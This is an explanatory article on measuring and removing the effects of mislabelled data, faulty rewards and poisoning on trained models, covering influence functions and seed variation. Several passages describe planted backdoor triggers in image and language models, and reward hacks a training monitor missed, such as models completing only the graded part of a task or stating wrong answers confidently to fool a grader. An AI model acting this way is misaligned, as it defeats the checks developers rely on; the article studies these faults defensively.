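# Measuring the effect of corrupted training data on a trained model after the fact

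## Wrong labels and faulty rewards discovered after training

Errors in training data can cause errors in a model, and developers often don't find the data errors until after training. An audit may find a batch of photographs with the wrong labels, or an engineer may notice that the program scoring a model's answers has been rewarding the wrong thing. By then, people may already be using the model. The developer wants to know how much it differs from the model that would have resulted without the fault, and whether anything short of retraining can remove the difference.

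Corrupted data means training examples with wrong labels, content or rewards, whether by accident or by design. A faulty reward is a score that rewards the wrong thing or depends on information it should not use.

### Learning from labelled examples

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, which in big models run to billions. A photograph or a stretch of text goes in, and a probability for each possible answer comes out. In supervised training the developer supplies inputs with the right answer attached, the label. A loss function turns the gap between output and label into one number, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. The gradient is the list of slopes of that loss, one per parameter, and each training step moves every parameter a little way down its slope:

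new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Training continues batch by batch for thousands or millions of steps. Language models learn from text in the same way, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the label. Developers often add a shorter round of training on example replies, called supervised fine-tuning.

Nothing in this procedure checks the label. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". With the right label the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and the step pushes the score for "cat" up with a force of 0.1. If an annotator has typed "dog", the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.30, and the step pushes the score down with a force of 0.9. One wrong label offsets nine right ones. If a tenth of all cat photographs carry the label "dog", and nothing in the pictures sets them apart, the pushes cancel at a probability of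 0.9 and the model settles there. It still answers "cat" every time, and only its confidence bears a trace of the errors. If half of them carry the wrong label, it settles at 0.5 and the answers are coin tosses. (A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels, in which case the sum no longer holds.)

Training software draws random starting values and shuffles the order of the examples, and a number set at the start, the random seed, determines both. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an account of fine-tuning experiments, held the data, settings and number of steps fixed and varied only the seed. The spread between runs was roughly twice the sampling error usually quoted for a benchmark score. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025)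 compared the predictions of language models that differed only in seed at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. The predictions converged early, then diverged sharply, and those of the smaller models never converged again. The clean counterpart is therefore usually a range of possible models, and a developer will struggle to attribute any difference smaller than that range to a fault.

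### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a reward, a single number for how good the result was. The model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a reply. One prompt and its reply often make up a whole episode, as in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), though a model that operates a computer may take many steps in an episode. Several current methods, including Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), draw a group of replies to the same prompt, then make those that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so. If a bug adds the same bonus to every reply in the group, the bonus cancels out, but a bonus that only some replies receive moves the model towards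 whatever those replies have in common.

The score comes from either reward code or a reward model, which Verma (2026), in the field guide *What Broke & Why*, calls a program and a learned judge. Reward code might run a unit test or check an answer for an exact match. A reward model is a separate network that developers fit to human comparisons of replies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe, in which developers first do supervised fine-tuning, then fit the reward model, then run reinforcement learning against it. The fitting assumes that a person prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), and adjusts the scores to match the recorded choices. Both reward code and reward models are proxies for the true quality of a reply, which the developer cannot compute. Many recipes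 add a penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point, which limits how far a bad proxy can pull it, though some recent ones omit the penalty.

A wrong reward can change which data a model trains on next, because in reinforcement learning the model produces its own later training data. A wrong label in a fixed set of photographs doesn't change which pictures follow. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) illustrates this with a learner that chooses twice between two slot machines. Suppose the learner starts with even odds and picks machine 1, and a bug reports a win where there was none. Under Rege's update rule with a step size of 0.5, the chance of picking machine 1 again rises from 50% to 73%, so the learner is less likely to see data from machine 2.

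### The kinds of fault

Random label errors are the simplest case. An annotator labeling thousands of pictures occasionally clicks "dog" for a cat, with no pattern to the mistakes. If the mistakes are few, the correct labels outweigh them, as in the sum above.

Systematic mislabelling does more damage than the same number of random errors, because the errors all bias the model in the same direction. Annotators who misread a guideline on how to tell maples from oaks will repeatedly get the same trees wrong. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) imitates this by swapping labels between two image classes for half the images in each. It cites earlier work reporting that random label flips reduce the accuracy of the best possible classifier most when they stay within two classes.

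In deliberate poisoning, someone plants corrupted examples in the training data. In the standard demonstration, which Goel and colleagues also ran, researchers whiten a small patch of pixels in the bottom right corner of some training images and relabel those images as a single class. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but misclassifies any image with the patch. A developer who does not know about the patch has no reason to test for it.

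A reward can unintentionally favor the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins by the company's models to a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Although the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, mentions rose over training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

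The last kind is reward code that receives information it should not. Developers check the reasoning a model writes before its answer for signs of misbehaviour, but this text is weaker evidence once rewards have shaped it. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that reward code had received this text in about 8% of one model's reinforcement-learning episodes. The rewards may still look sensible, so an engineer who checks only whether good answers scored well would miss the problem.

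Wrong labels and faulty rewards often go unnoticed until after training because the metrics developers monitor are computed from those same labels and rewards. Loss falls as the model fits wrong labels better. Similarly, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that reward curves look healthy while a model exploits a flawed reward model, and that the decline in quality shows up only in review after release unless someone compares the curves with human ratings. The paper also describes a one-line coding mistake in a widely available implementation of GRPO that replaced a per-token quantity with an average over the sequence, yet the loss still went down. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

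### Why developers often cannot retrain

The obvious remedy is to correct the data and train again, but the first obstacle is the amount of computation this takes. Verma describes the published frontier of reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on dozens of processors for two weeks, which covers only one stage of training for a model of moderate size. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, call retraining large language models for comparison "often prohibitively expensive". Results also vary between random seeds, so a careful comparison takes several runs with the fault and several without.

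Goel and colleagues write that a developer may prefer to repair a model already in service rather than withdraw it, because customers need uninterrupted service and the developer has already spent money on the model. A developer who retrains still has to decide what users get in the meantime.

Later models may have inherited the fault, and retraining the original model does not fix them. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a verbal tic, the model produces the tic more often, and its outputs go into the supervised fine-tuning data, where the model picks the tic up again. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone knew the cause. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the same worry about a model's reasoning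 text, or chain of thought (CoT). If developers use that text to start off the next model, the new model could partly inherit the old one's flaws.

An exact rerun of training needs the original data in the original order, the same software versions and the same settings. For reinforcement learning, it also needs the reward code and the environments, which are the simulated tasks in which the model acted. Part of this is sometimes lost, for example when web pages change or suppliers withdraw datasets. The developer can then still train a new model with substitutes, but will not know whether a difference from the original model comes from correcting the fault or from the substitutes.

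### Why only part of the bad data turns up

Developers cannot read every example in a set of millions, so they inspect samples, which works well for finding common faults. Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught a fault present in 8% of episodes, if the checker knew what to look for. The chance that 100 random draws all miss such a fault is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. If a fault is in only 0.01% of episodes, 100 draws would miss it about 99% of the time, and a developer would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

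Finding every corrupted example is much harder than finding a few. A check of 1% of the data will find about 1% of the corrupted examples, and the developer has to infer the rest from those. When OpenAI searched for its model's habit of mentioning goblins, it found that the habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A word list written in advance would have missed the pigeons and removed legitimate uses of "frog". Goel and colleagues think that inferring the rest may be impossible for poisoned images in realistic conditions, where few examples are known, the data has many dimensions and the manipulation is designed to be inconspicuous.

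Goel and colleagues assume that the examples found are a fair sample of the ones missed. This holds when someone inspects at random, but not necessarily when an automatic monitor does the finding. Anthropic ran part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, which are tricks that collect reward without doing the task properly. It flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. The hacks it missed were subtler, such as completing only the part of a task that a grader would check, or stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. A developer who removed everything the monitor flagged would still be left with these.

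Even full retraining can leave a fault intact if some of the corrupted data remains. Goel and colleagues poisoned 1% of a training set, 500 images, and then retrained from scratch without the poisoned images that a developer was assumed to have found. Retraining brought no improvement on images with the patch used in the poisoning until at least 80% of the poisoned images were removed. With swapped labels, performance improved steadily as more of the bad examples were removed, so the benefit of a partial clean-up depends on the kind of fault.

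### Estimating, removing and certifying

A developer in this position may try to do three things. The first is to estimate how much the fault changed some behaviour of the model, compared with the clean counterpart. The second is to remove the harm by changing the model, which is called corrective unlearning when only part of the corrupted data is known. The third is to certify that the fault's effect on the model is below a stated limit, which an outside auditor may also do. People conflate these tasks, but each requires something the others do not provide.

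An estimate of a fault's effect compares the trained model with a hypothetical one trained without the fault. It may show that the fault lowered accuracy on cat photographs by three points without showing how to recover them. The estimate can also include the effects of other changes. OpenAI found that ChatGPT mentioned goblins 2.75 times as often after the release of GPT-5.1 as before it, but successive releases differ in many ways besides one reward, and the rise reflects all of those differences together.

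A good estimate of the loss is not enough to certify a model, because certification depends on the worst plausible case and an estimate gives the most likely one. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.5 points of accuracy, the estimated loss is 0.2 points, and variation between training seeds makes that estimate uncertain by 1 point either way. The estimate is within the limit, but a loss of 1.2 points is still possible. More runs might narrow the range, if the developer has the budget for them. A developer who can show that the loss is at most 0.1 points may certify the model without correcting the fault.

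A symptom can also disappear while its cause stays in the parameters. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, then rose again in GPT-5.5, which had never offered that personality. OpenAI added an instruction against talking about creatures to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that removes the instruction. A low count of goblin mentions under Codex's default settings would therefore be weak evidence that the model itself had lost the tendency.

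Even when a repair removes the effect of corrupted data, the developer may be unable to confirm it. Goel and colleagues could tell whether a repair had worked because they had planted the white patch themselves and could test the model on pictures that contained it. A developer who has found some odd labels, but doesn't know that a patch links them, might apply the same repair with complete success and have no test to show it.

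## What "the effect of the bad data" means

Estimating, removing and certifying all compare the trained model with its clean counterpart. The comparison gives a number only once the developer has settled what to measure, how the data would have differed, and what training would have followed. Li and colleagues write influence as an expected difference:

influence = E[B(clean counterpart) − B(actual model)]

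Here B is the measured behaviour, such as the percentage of harmful replies in a test, and E is the average over the randomness in training and testing. If a model gives harmful replies in 9% of tests and its clean counterparts average 6%, the influence of cleaning the data is −3 points, meaning the fault added 3 points.

Li and colleagues use "specification" for the combined choice of behaviour, intervention (the change to the data) and training process assumed afterwards. Each of these choices can change the answer a lot, even in a case small enough to work out by hand.

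### The three choices in a small example

Suppose a training set contains 100 blurred photographs that a classifier cannot tell apart. Sixty are labeled "cat" and forty are labeled "dog", but thirty of the forty labeled "dog" actually show cats. The model learns to match the proportions of the labels, so it gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 for each photograph.

The effect of the bad data depends on what the developer does to it. Deleting the thirty wrong examples leaves 70 labels, of which 60 are "cat", and raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.86. Correcting them raises it to 0.90, and halving their weight raises it to 0.71. The influence on the probability is thus 0.26, 0.30 or 0.11. Deletion raises the probability less than correction because it also removes thirty pictures of cats. It may still be the only option for a developer who knows that some labels are wrong but doesn't know the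 right ones. For a faulty reward, the developer could drop the affected episodes, give them less weight, or score them again with repaired code. New scores would also change the replies the model later produces and learns from.

The choice of behaviour matters just as much. If B is the answer the model gives, the influence of correcting the labels is zero, because the model answers "cat" either way. If B is the probability, the influence is 0.30. If B is the loss on a cat photograph, correcting the labels lowers it from 0.51 to 0.11. Developers usually care about an event, such as a wrong answer or a harmful reply. Most estimation methods need a gradient, which an event doesn't have because it either happens or doesn't. These methods replace the event with a surrogate such as the loss, the logit (the raw score of one answer before the model turns scores into probabilities) or the margin (the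 right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers).

Finally, the effect depends on the training process. Full retraining on the corrected labels gives "cat" a probability of 0.90. A local update changes the finished model slightly, and a single gradient step of size 1 on the score for "cat" raises the probability only to 0.67. Further optimisation from the finished model repeats such steps until the loss stops falling, and here it also ends at 0.90. In a large network it may end somewhere else, since the loss has many low points and the finished model is already near one of them. Full retraining shows what model the developer would have had, while the other two processes show what the existing model would become, which is a different question but a reasonable one to ask before a repair.

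Li and colleagues sorted the common estimation methods by the choices each one makes. Leave-one-out removes an example and retrains. Influence functions, which use the finished model's gradients and curvature, correspond to giving an example very slightly more weight and letting the finished model settle again nearby. Gradient similarity corresponds to one training step on the example, and trajectory methods combine such steps over training. Influence functions, gradient similarity and trajectory methods all measure the effect on the loss by default. Rege cites work by Bae and colleagues that found a similar gap in practice between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining. Even where influence-function calculations fail to match retraining, they can track a "proximal response", roughly how the finished model would shift while staying close to its current state.

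### Exact answers that disagree

When two methods rank the same training examples differently, researchers commonly blame approximation. Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of specification could cause the disagreement without any approximation. They trained a multinomial logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They added a small penalty on large parameters, which gives the loss a single lowest point, so training always ends at the same model and the effect of changing one example can be computed almost exactly. Each run used 20,000 training images. For each of 1,000 query images, they ranked 1,000 training images by influence, and they repeated this with three random draws of the data.

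They started from one specification, changed one choice at a time, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. They also measured the overlap between the top 5% of each ranking.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap of top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
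| Behaviour | loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour | loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | removal and very slight extra weight | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | removal and heavy extra weight | 0.771 | 59% |
| Training process | one step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| Training process | one step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 38% |

The soft margin gives the same ranking as the loss because each is a fixed function of the other. The hard margin, described above, is the lead over the strongest rival. The logit doesn't include the rivals' scores. A training image can raise the logit, or raw score, for "shirt" while raising the one for "pullover" even more, so the probability of "shirt" goes down. The loss and the logit agreed on the direction of an image's influence only 57% of the time.

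One step and re-optimisation show near-zero agreement because one step moves each parameter in proportion to its slope, while re-optimisation goes all the way to the new lowest point, which can lie far off in directions where the loss is almost flat. Li and colleagues added a stabilising constant to the curvature, so the figure is approximate, but that alone seems unlikely to have taken τ from near 1 to near 0. On a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the comparisons of behaviour and training process gave much the same results, but the agreement between removal and extra weight fell to about zero. Some of that drop may be numerical error, because a network's loss has no single lowest point, which makes its reference values harder to compute.

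Li and colleagues call such disagreement specification mismatch, and use approximation error only for the gap between an estimate and the exact value under the same specification. To measure approximation error, they held the specification fixed and made the change larger. Agreement with the exact ranking fell as the step size or the added weight grew, except when the behaviour was the logit, which in this model is linear in the parameters. The probability in the blurred photographs example is not linear, so a straight-line estimate works only for small changes. Following the slope at 0.60 predicts a probability of 0.672 after the single step, close to the true value of 0.669. Extending the same line to the score the model would reach on corrected labels predicts 1.03, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

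A developer who gets conflicting results from two methods should therefore first check whether the methods estimate the same thing. If they do, at least one is inaccurate, but the conflict alone doesn't show which.

The choice of behaviour also determines which faults a developer will find. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. They gave 500 questions a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation copied from a different question. They then ranked the examples by estimated influence and scored how well each ranking put one type of corrupted example first, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.1. For wrong answers, rankings based on the answer's logit or margin scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while rankings based on the loss over the explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13. The pattern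 reversed for wrong explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

They also planted 500 poisoned examples that taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. They used a trajectory method to find the 10% of examples with the most influence on the logit of the wrong answer. Retraining without those examples cut the success rate to 5.3%, against 5.0% after removing exactly the poisoned ones. When Li and colleagues instead measured influence on questions without the trigger, or with it in the wrong context, no surrogate scored above 0.309. A developer who doesn't know of the trigger has no reason to choose the right behaviour to measure, as with Goel and colleagues' white patch.

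### How widely clean models vary

The logistic regression had one best model. A large network's result varies with the seed, so the E in the definition averages over the clean models that different seeds would produce, and some behaviours vary widely among them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Only 2 of 12 open-source models showed it consistently across seeds. In the others it was absent or depended on the run, so a single clean rerun would be weak evidence about whether bad data caused it.

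The spread also differs between behaviours of the same model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs that differed only in seed always reasoned in Greek, and their average reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. But the share of replies that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. With very few reruns, a developer could measure a fault's effect on the language of the reasoning, but not its effect on the format of the answer.

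Testing one model carefully doesn't remove this problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model with three seeds under each of two reward objectives and compared one measure of its behaviour with control conditions. Under one objective, the measured effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant against its own controls, but the sign varied with the seed. A significant result in one run therefore shows that the model has the property, but not that the reward caused it.

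### Influence on the whole distribution

Averaging can hide an effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as a draw from a probability distribution over models, and define influence as the difference between two distributions. Let X be the measured behaviour of a model trained on the full data, and Y the same behaviour for a model trained without some example. The distributional influence of the example is

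Δ(distribution of X, distribution of Y)

where Δ is any measure of how far apart two distributions are. They give three versions:

- Mean influence is E(X) − E(Y), the difference in averages. Its sign is opposite to the convention above, since the actual model comes first.
- Variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X), which is positive if removing the example makes runs less consistent.
- Wasserstein influence is the smallest typical distance by which the results in one distribution would have to move to reproduce the other. It responds to changes in both average and spread.

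Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three runs on the full data score 5, 6 and 7, and three runs without one training example score 2, 6 and 10. Both sets average 6, so the mean influence is zero, but removing the example raises the variance from 0.67 to 10.67. The Wasserstein distance here is the square root of the average squared gap between the two sets of scores, paired from lowest to highest. The gaps are 3, 0 and 3, so the distance is about 2.4.

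Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same pattern in a small synthetic task, where a network fits a curve through points. Removing point 30 moved the average prediction at a test location the most. Removing point 31 moved the average only modestly but sharply widened the spread between runs, so point 31 was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. On MNIST handwritten digits, they used influence functions to pick training images whose removal should change the variance of a measurement while barely changing its mean, and retraining confirmed this.

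They then retrained small networks on random subsets of two datasets, and ranked the subsets by their influence on the mean and on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on one dataset and 11% on the other, about as much as unrelated rankings would. A developer who screens faults by their average effect could therefore miss one that does harm mainly by making training unpredictable. Influence on variance is also harder to estimate. Of the methods they tried, only unrolled differentiation, which traces an example's effect through every training step, captured it well.

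They also explain why leave-one-out retraining so often fails to match estimates. Removing one example shifts the distribution so little that random variation hides the shift when there are only a few runs. On a dataset of concrete strengths, the correlation between the estimated and actual average effects approached 90% only when they used hundreds of seeds per case. A fault that affected a large part of the training data should be easier to detect than one missing example, though how much easier depends on how strongly it changes the model's behaviour.

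### Influence as a test between two explanations

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) measures how easily someone could detect a change in the model's behaviour, rather than how large the change is. An observer sees the behaviour of a trained model and must decide whether some set of examples was in its training data. The observer can make two errors, declaring the examples absent when they were present (type I) or present when they were absent (type II). Lowering the rate of one error raises the rate of the other, so the f-influence of the examples is a curve that gives the lowest possible type II rate for each type I rate. If the examples made no difference, the observer can do no better than guess at random.

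Because training is random, two examples may have no natural order of influence, so a single number can't replace the curve. Panda and colleagues imagine that removing example d₁ always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing d₂ raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Both have a mean influence of 0.1 points. A developer who will retrain once should remove d₁, but one who will train many times and keep the best model gains more from removing d₂.

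For practical use, the curve can be reduced to one number, μ. The two sets of models are then as hard to tell apart as two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. An observer who accepts a 5% rate of type I errors makes type II errors 74% of the time at μ = 1 and 9% of the time at μ = 3. The argument for using a single number resembles the central limit theorem. Training consists of many small steps, and the combined curve of many nearly identical steps approaches the curve for two such bell curves. The result is an idealisation because the step size and the data change during real training.

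Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with the suspect examples and hundreds without. The f-INE algorithm instead uses a single run. At successive points in that run, it compares the gradient for the test question with the gradients for batches that contain the suspect examples and for batches that don't, and it treats these two sets of comparisons as its two samples. It also trains an auxiliary model alongside to cancel out correlations. Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, by adding 50 instructions with replies that were subtly negative about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set. Over 60% of the planted instructions appeared in the top fifth of the f-INE ranking, against 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. f-INE's scores also varied much less than LESS's across three training runs.

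Ranking planted examples near the top is easier than accurately estimating the size of an effect. The algorithm reports the largest μ over all thresholds it tries, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Even an exact μ measures how easily an effect can be detected rather than how much harm it does. If runs hardly vary, a 0.1-point drop in accuracy gives a very large μ, while a serious change in a behaviour that varies a lot between runs can give a small one.

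### Nine per cent, and five clean reruns

Suppose a developer finds a fault in the reward code after training a model that shows a bad behaviour in 9% of tests. The developer repairs the code and trains five more models from scratch, changing nothing else except the seed. The new models show the behaviour in 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12% of tests, with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. These numbers are invented.

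The best single estimate is that the fault added 3 points, but the evidence that it added anything is weak. The model is only 0.8 standard deviations above the clean mean, and one of the five clean models did worse. If the fault had no effect, this model would be a sixth draw from the same distribution, and it would rank among the worst two of the six one time in three. Five reruns could never have given strong evidence by this test, because even with a harmless fault, the model would be the worst of the six one time in six. To bring that down to one in twenty, the developer would need 19 clean reruns.

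The developer also hasn't shown that the fault was harmless. If the clean models' results follow a bell-shaped distribution, a 95% interval for their average runs from about 1% to 11%, and the developer has only one faulty model to compare with them. If faulty runs vary as much as clean ones, the average effect of the fault could lie anywhere from roughly −9 to +15 points. The developer also can't tell from one faulty model whether the fault made training less consistent, so the variance influence remains unknown.

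Without the fault, this particular model would have done anywhere from 7 points better to 3 points worse, depending on which of the five reruns it is compared with. Rerunning with the original seed would pick out one value, but matching runs by seed is a convention that the developer adopts. Once the rewards differ, the model changes, and the same seed leads to different replies. If no further fact singles out one rerun as the true counterpart, the question of what this model would have done has no single answer, which matters to anyone who has to approve it.

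If each model took 1,000 tests, the 9% is accurate to within about 2 points, so the developer knows this model's behaviour far better than its cause. If the limit for release is 5%, the model fails whatever effect the fault had. Two of the five clean models also fail, so repairing the reward and retraining once could easily produce another model that fails.

Real experiments with five runs have a similar problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 on a benchmark of harmful replies. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how many training steps pass before at least half of a model's replies exploit a flaw in the reward. They trained ten models under each of eight recipes, and repeatedly used five runs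 to predict the median of the other five from the same recipe. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, partly because the median being predicted is noisy too.

More runs make the effect easier to detect, but the number required can be large. With a standard deviation of 3.8 points, a test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 25 runs with the fault and 25 without to detect a true average difference of 3 points four times out of five. For a difference of 1.5 points, it needs about 100 of each.

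## Estimating the effect from the finished model with influence functions

A developer who can't retrain a model dozens of times usually has the finished model and its training data. Influence functions use these to estimate how the model would change if some of the examples counted for less. The method comes from robust statistics, where Hampel, Cook and others used it in the 1970s to judge how much one observation affects a fitted result. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, credit Koh and Liang with bringing it to machine learning in 2017. Most later work either speeds up Koh and Liang's calculation or tests its accuracy.

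### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss J(θ) over N examples as small as possible. At the lowest point, θ*, every slope is zero. Writing ∇ for the gradient:

∇J(θ*) = 0

Suppose that one example, z, counts for slightly less. Training would then minimise

J(θ) − ε × L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on that example and ε is a small number. At ε = 0 nothing has changed. At ε = 1/N the example has gone completely, since 1/N is the weight it had in the average. As ε grows, the lowest point moves by some amount Δ, and the slopes at the new point must again be zero:

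∇J(θ* + Δ) − ε × ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

For a small move, the first term is roughly H × Δ, where H is the curvature (the Hessian), a table of how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. The gradient of the example's own loss hardly changes over such a short distance, so its old value will do. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ ε × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ*)

The example's gradient gives the direction of the change in the parameters, and the curvature of the loss determines its size. The same gradient moves the parameters much further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves sharply, because moving them through a flat region raises the loss on the other examples less.

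To remove the example, set ε to 1/N. The change in a behaviour B then follows from its own gradient:

change in B ≈ (1/N) × ∇B(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For a group of bad examples, the developer sums this quantity over the group.

The derivation is exact only for a tiny change in a training example's weight, followed by re-optimisation near the finished model. Using it to estimate the effect of removing one example, or thousands, requires linear extrapolation from that tiny change. The derivation also assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training has reached it. Both conditions hold for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, but generally neither holds for a neural network.

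### One hundred numbers

The simplest model to check by hand is an average. Its parameter θ minimises the average of ½(θ − x)² over 100 numbers x, each of which should be 0. The best θ is their mean, the gradient for a number x is θ − x, and the curvature is 1.

Suppose a fault changes 5 of the numbers to 10. The mean becomes 0.5, and each corrupted number has a gradient of 0.5 − 10 = −9.5. According to the formula, removing one of them changes the mean by −9.5/100 = −0.095, and removing all five changes it by −0.475. The estimated clean mean is 0.025, and the true clean mean is 0. If the fault changes 30 numbers, the mean is 3, each gradient is −7, and the estimated change is −2.1. The estimated clean mean is then 0.9, while the true one is still 0.

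| Corrupted numbers | Mean | Estimated change | True change | Estimated clean mean | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.099 | −0.1 | 0.001 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.475 | −0.5 | 0.025 | 5% |
| 30 | 3 | −2.1 | −3 | 0.9 | 30% |
| 50 | 5 | −2.5 | −5 | 2.5 | 50% |

The relative error in the estimated change equals the share of the numbers that are corrupted. If that share is p, the mean is 10p and each corrupted number has a gradient of −10(1 − p). The estimated change is therefore −10p(1 − p), while the true change is −10p.

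The estimate falls short because H is the curvature for all 100 numbers, and deleting 30 of them also removes 30% of the curvature. Dividing −2.1 by the remaining 0.7 gives the exact answer, −3. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), describe this correction as a single Newton step on the remaining data and call it much more accurate than the uncorrected estimate. However, it requires inverting the curvature again for every group, and the scores of separate examples no longer add up to the group's score.

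Correcting the numbers instead of deleting them removes the error in this example. Replacing a 10 with a 0 takes away a gradient of −9.5 and adds one of 0.5, so the mean moves by −0.1 for each number and by −0.5 for all five. This works because the corrected numbers contribute the same curvature as the originals. With a real model, some error would remain because the curvature also changes as the parameters move.

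The choice of behaviour can add a second error. Suppose the developer wants to know the loss on a correct reading of 0, which is ½θ², or 0.125 when the mean is 0.5. The slope there is 0.5, so the formula predicts a change of 0.5 × −0.475, or about −0.24, which would make the loss negative. That is impossible. Putting the estimated mean of 0.025 into ½θ² gives 0.0003, much closer to the true value of 0. With a large model, the developer can similarly change a copy of the parameters by the estimated amount and run the test on that copy.

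### Faults that affect many examples

Large faults are harder to estimate than single errors because removing them changes the model more, but the formula may still rank them usefully. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of training examples correlated well across a range of real datasets, even where the predicted sizes were far off. They also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general.

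The example of the 100 numbers shows how both can be true. The estimates understate the effects of all groups of the same size by the same factor, so they rank those groups correctly. They can misrank groups of different sizes. A fault in 70 of the numbers shifts the mean by 7 and a fault in 30 shifts it by 3, but the estimated effect is 2.1 in both cases.

Adding up the scores of single examples also hides differences within a group. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a total near zero may mean that every example matters little, or that large effects cancel. They removed random 10% subsets of the MNIST handwritten digits and divided each subset into two clusters. In one case they examined closely, the clusters had opposite effects on several digits. So a fault that improves recognition of some digits and harms others could look harmless to a developer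 who checks only the average.

They also found larger errors in the estimates for groups whose members' scores varied more. Their correction restores an approximation of the missing curvature and rescales the contributions of the two clusters separately. In a test on a logistic regression that tells dogs from fish, with 30% of the training data removed, the R² between predicted and reference changes was 0.945 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.891 with a single rescaling for the whole group. However, Choi and colleagues drew their groups at random, while the examples that a real fault affects often have something in common. They also used a response near the current model as their reference instead of retraining. Bae and colleagues proposed this reference, which is explained in the discussion of neural networks below.

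### Approximating the curvature of a large model

For a model with a billion parameters, the curvature table has 10¹⁸ entries, and inverting it takes far more work than storing it. Koh and Liang avoided building the table. One of the methods they used, LiSSA, gets the result of the inversion by repeated multiplication. To divide 1 by a curvature of 0.5, for instance, start with r = 1 and keep replacing r with 1 + (1 − 0.5)r. The values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 approach the answer, 2. If the curvature is 0.01, the answer is 100, but after ten rounds r has only reached 10.5. Nearly flat directions therefore need many rounds, and each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) say in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that accurate results often take thousands of rounds.

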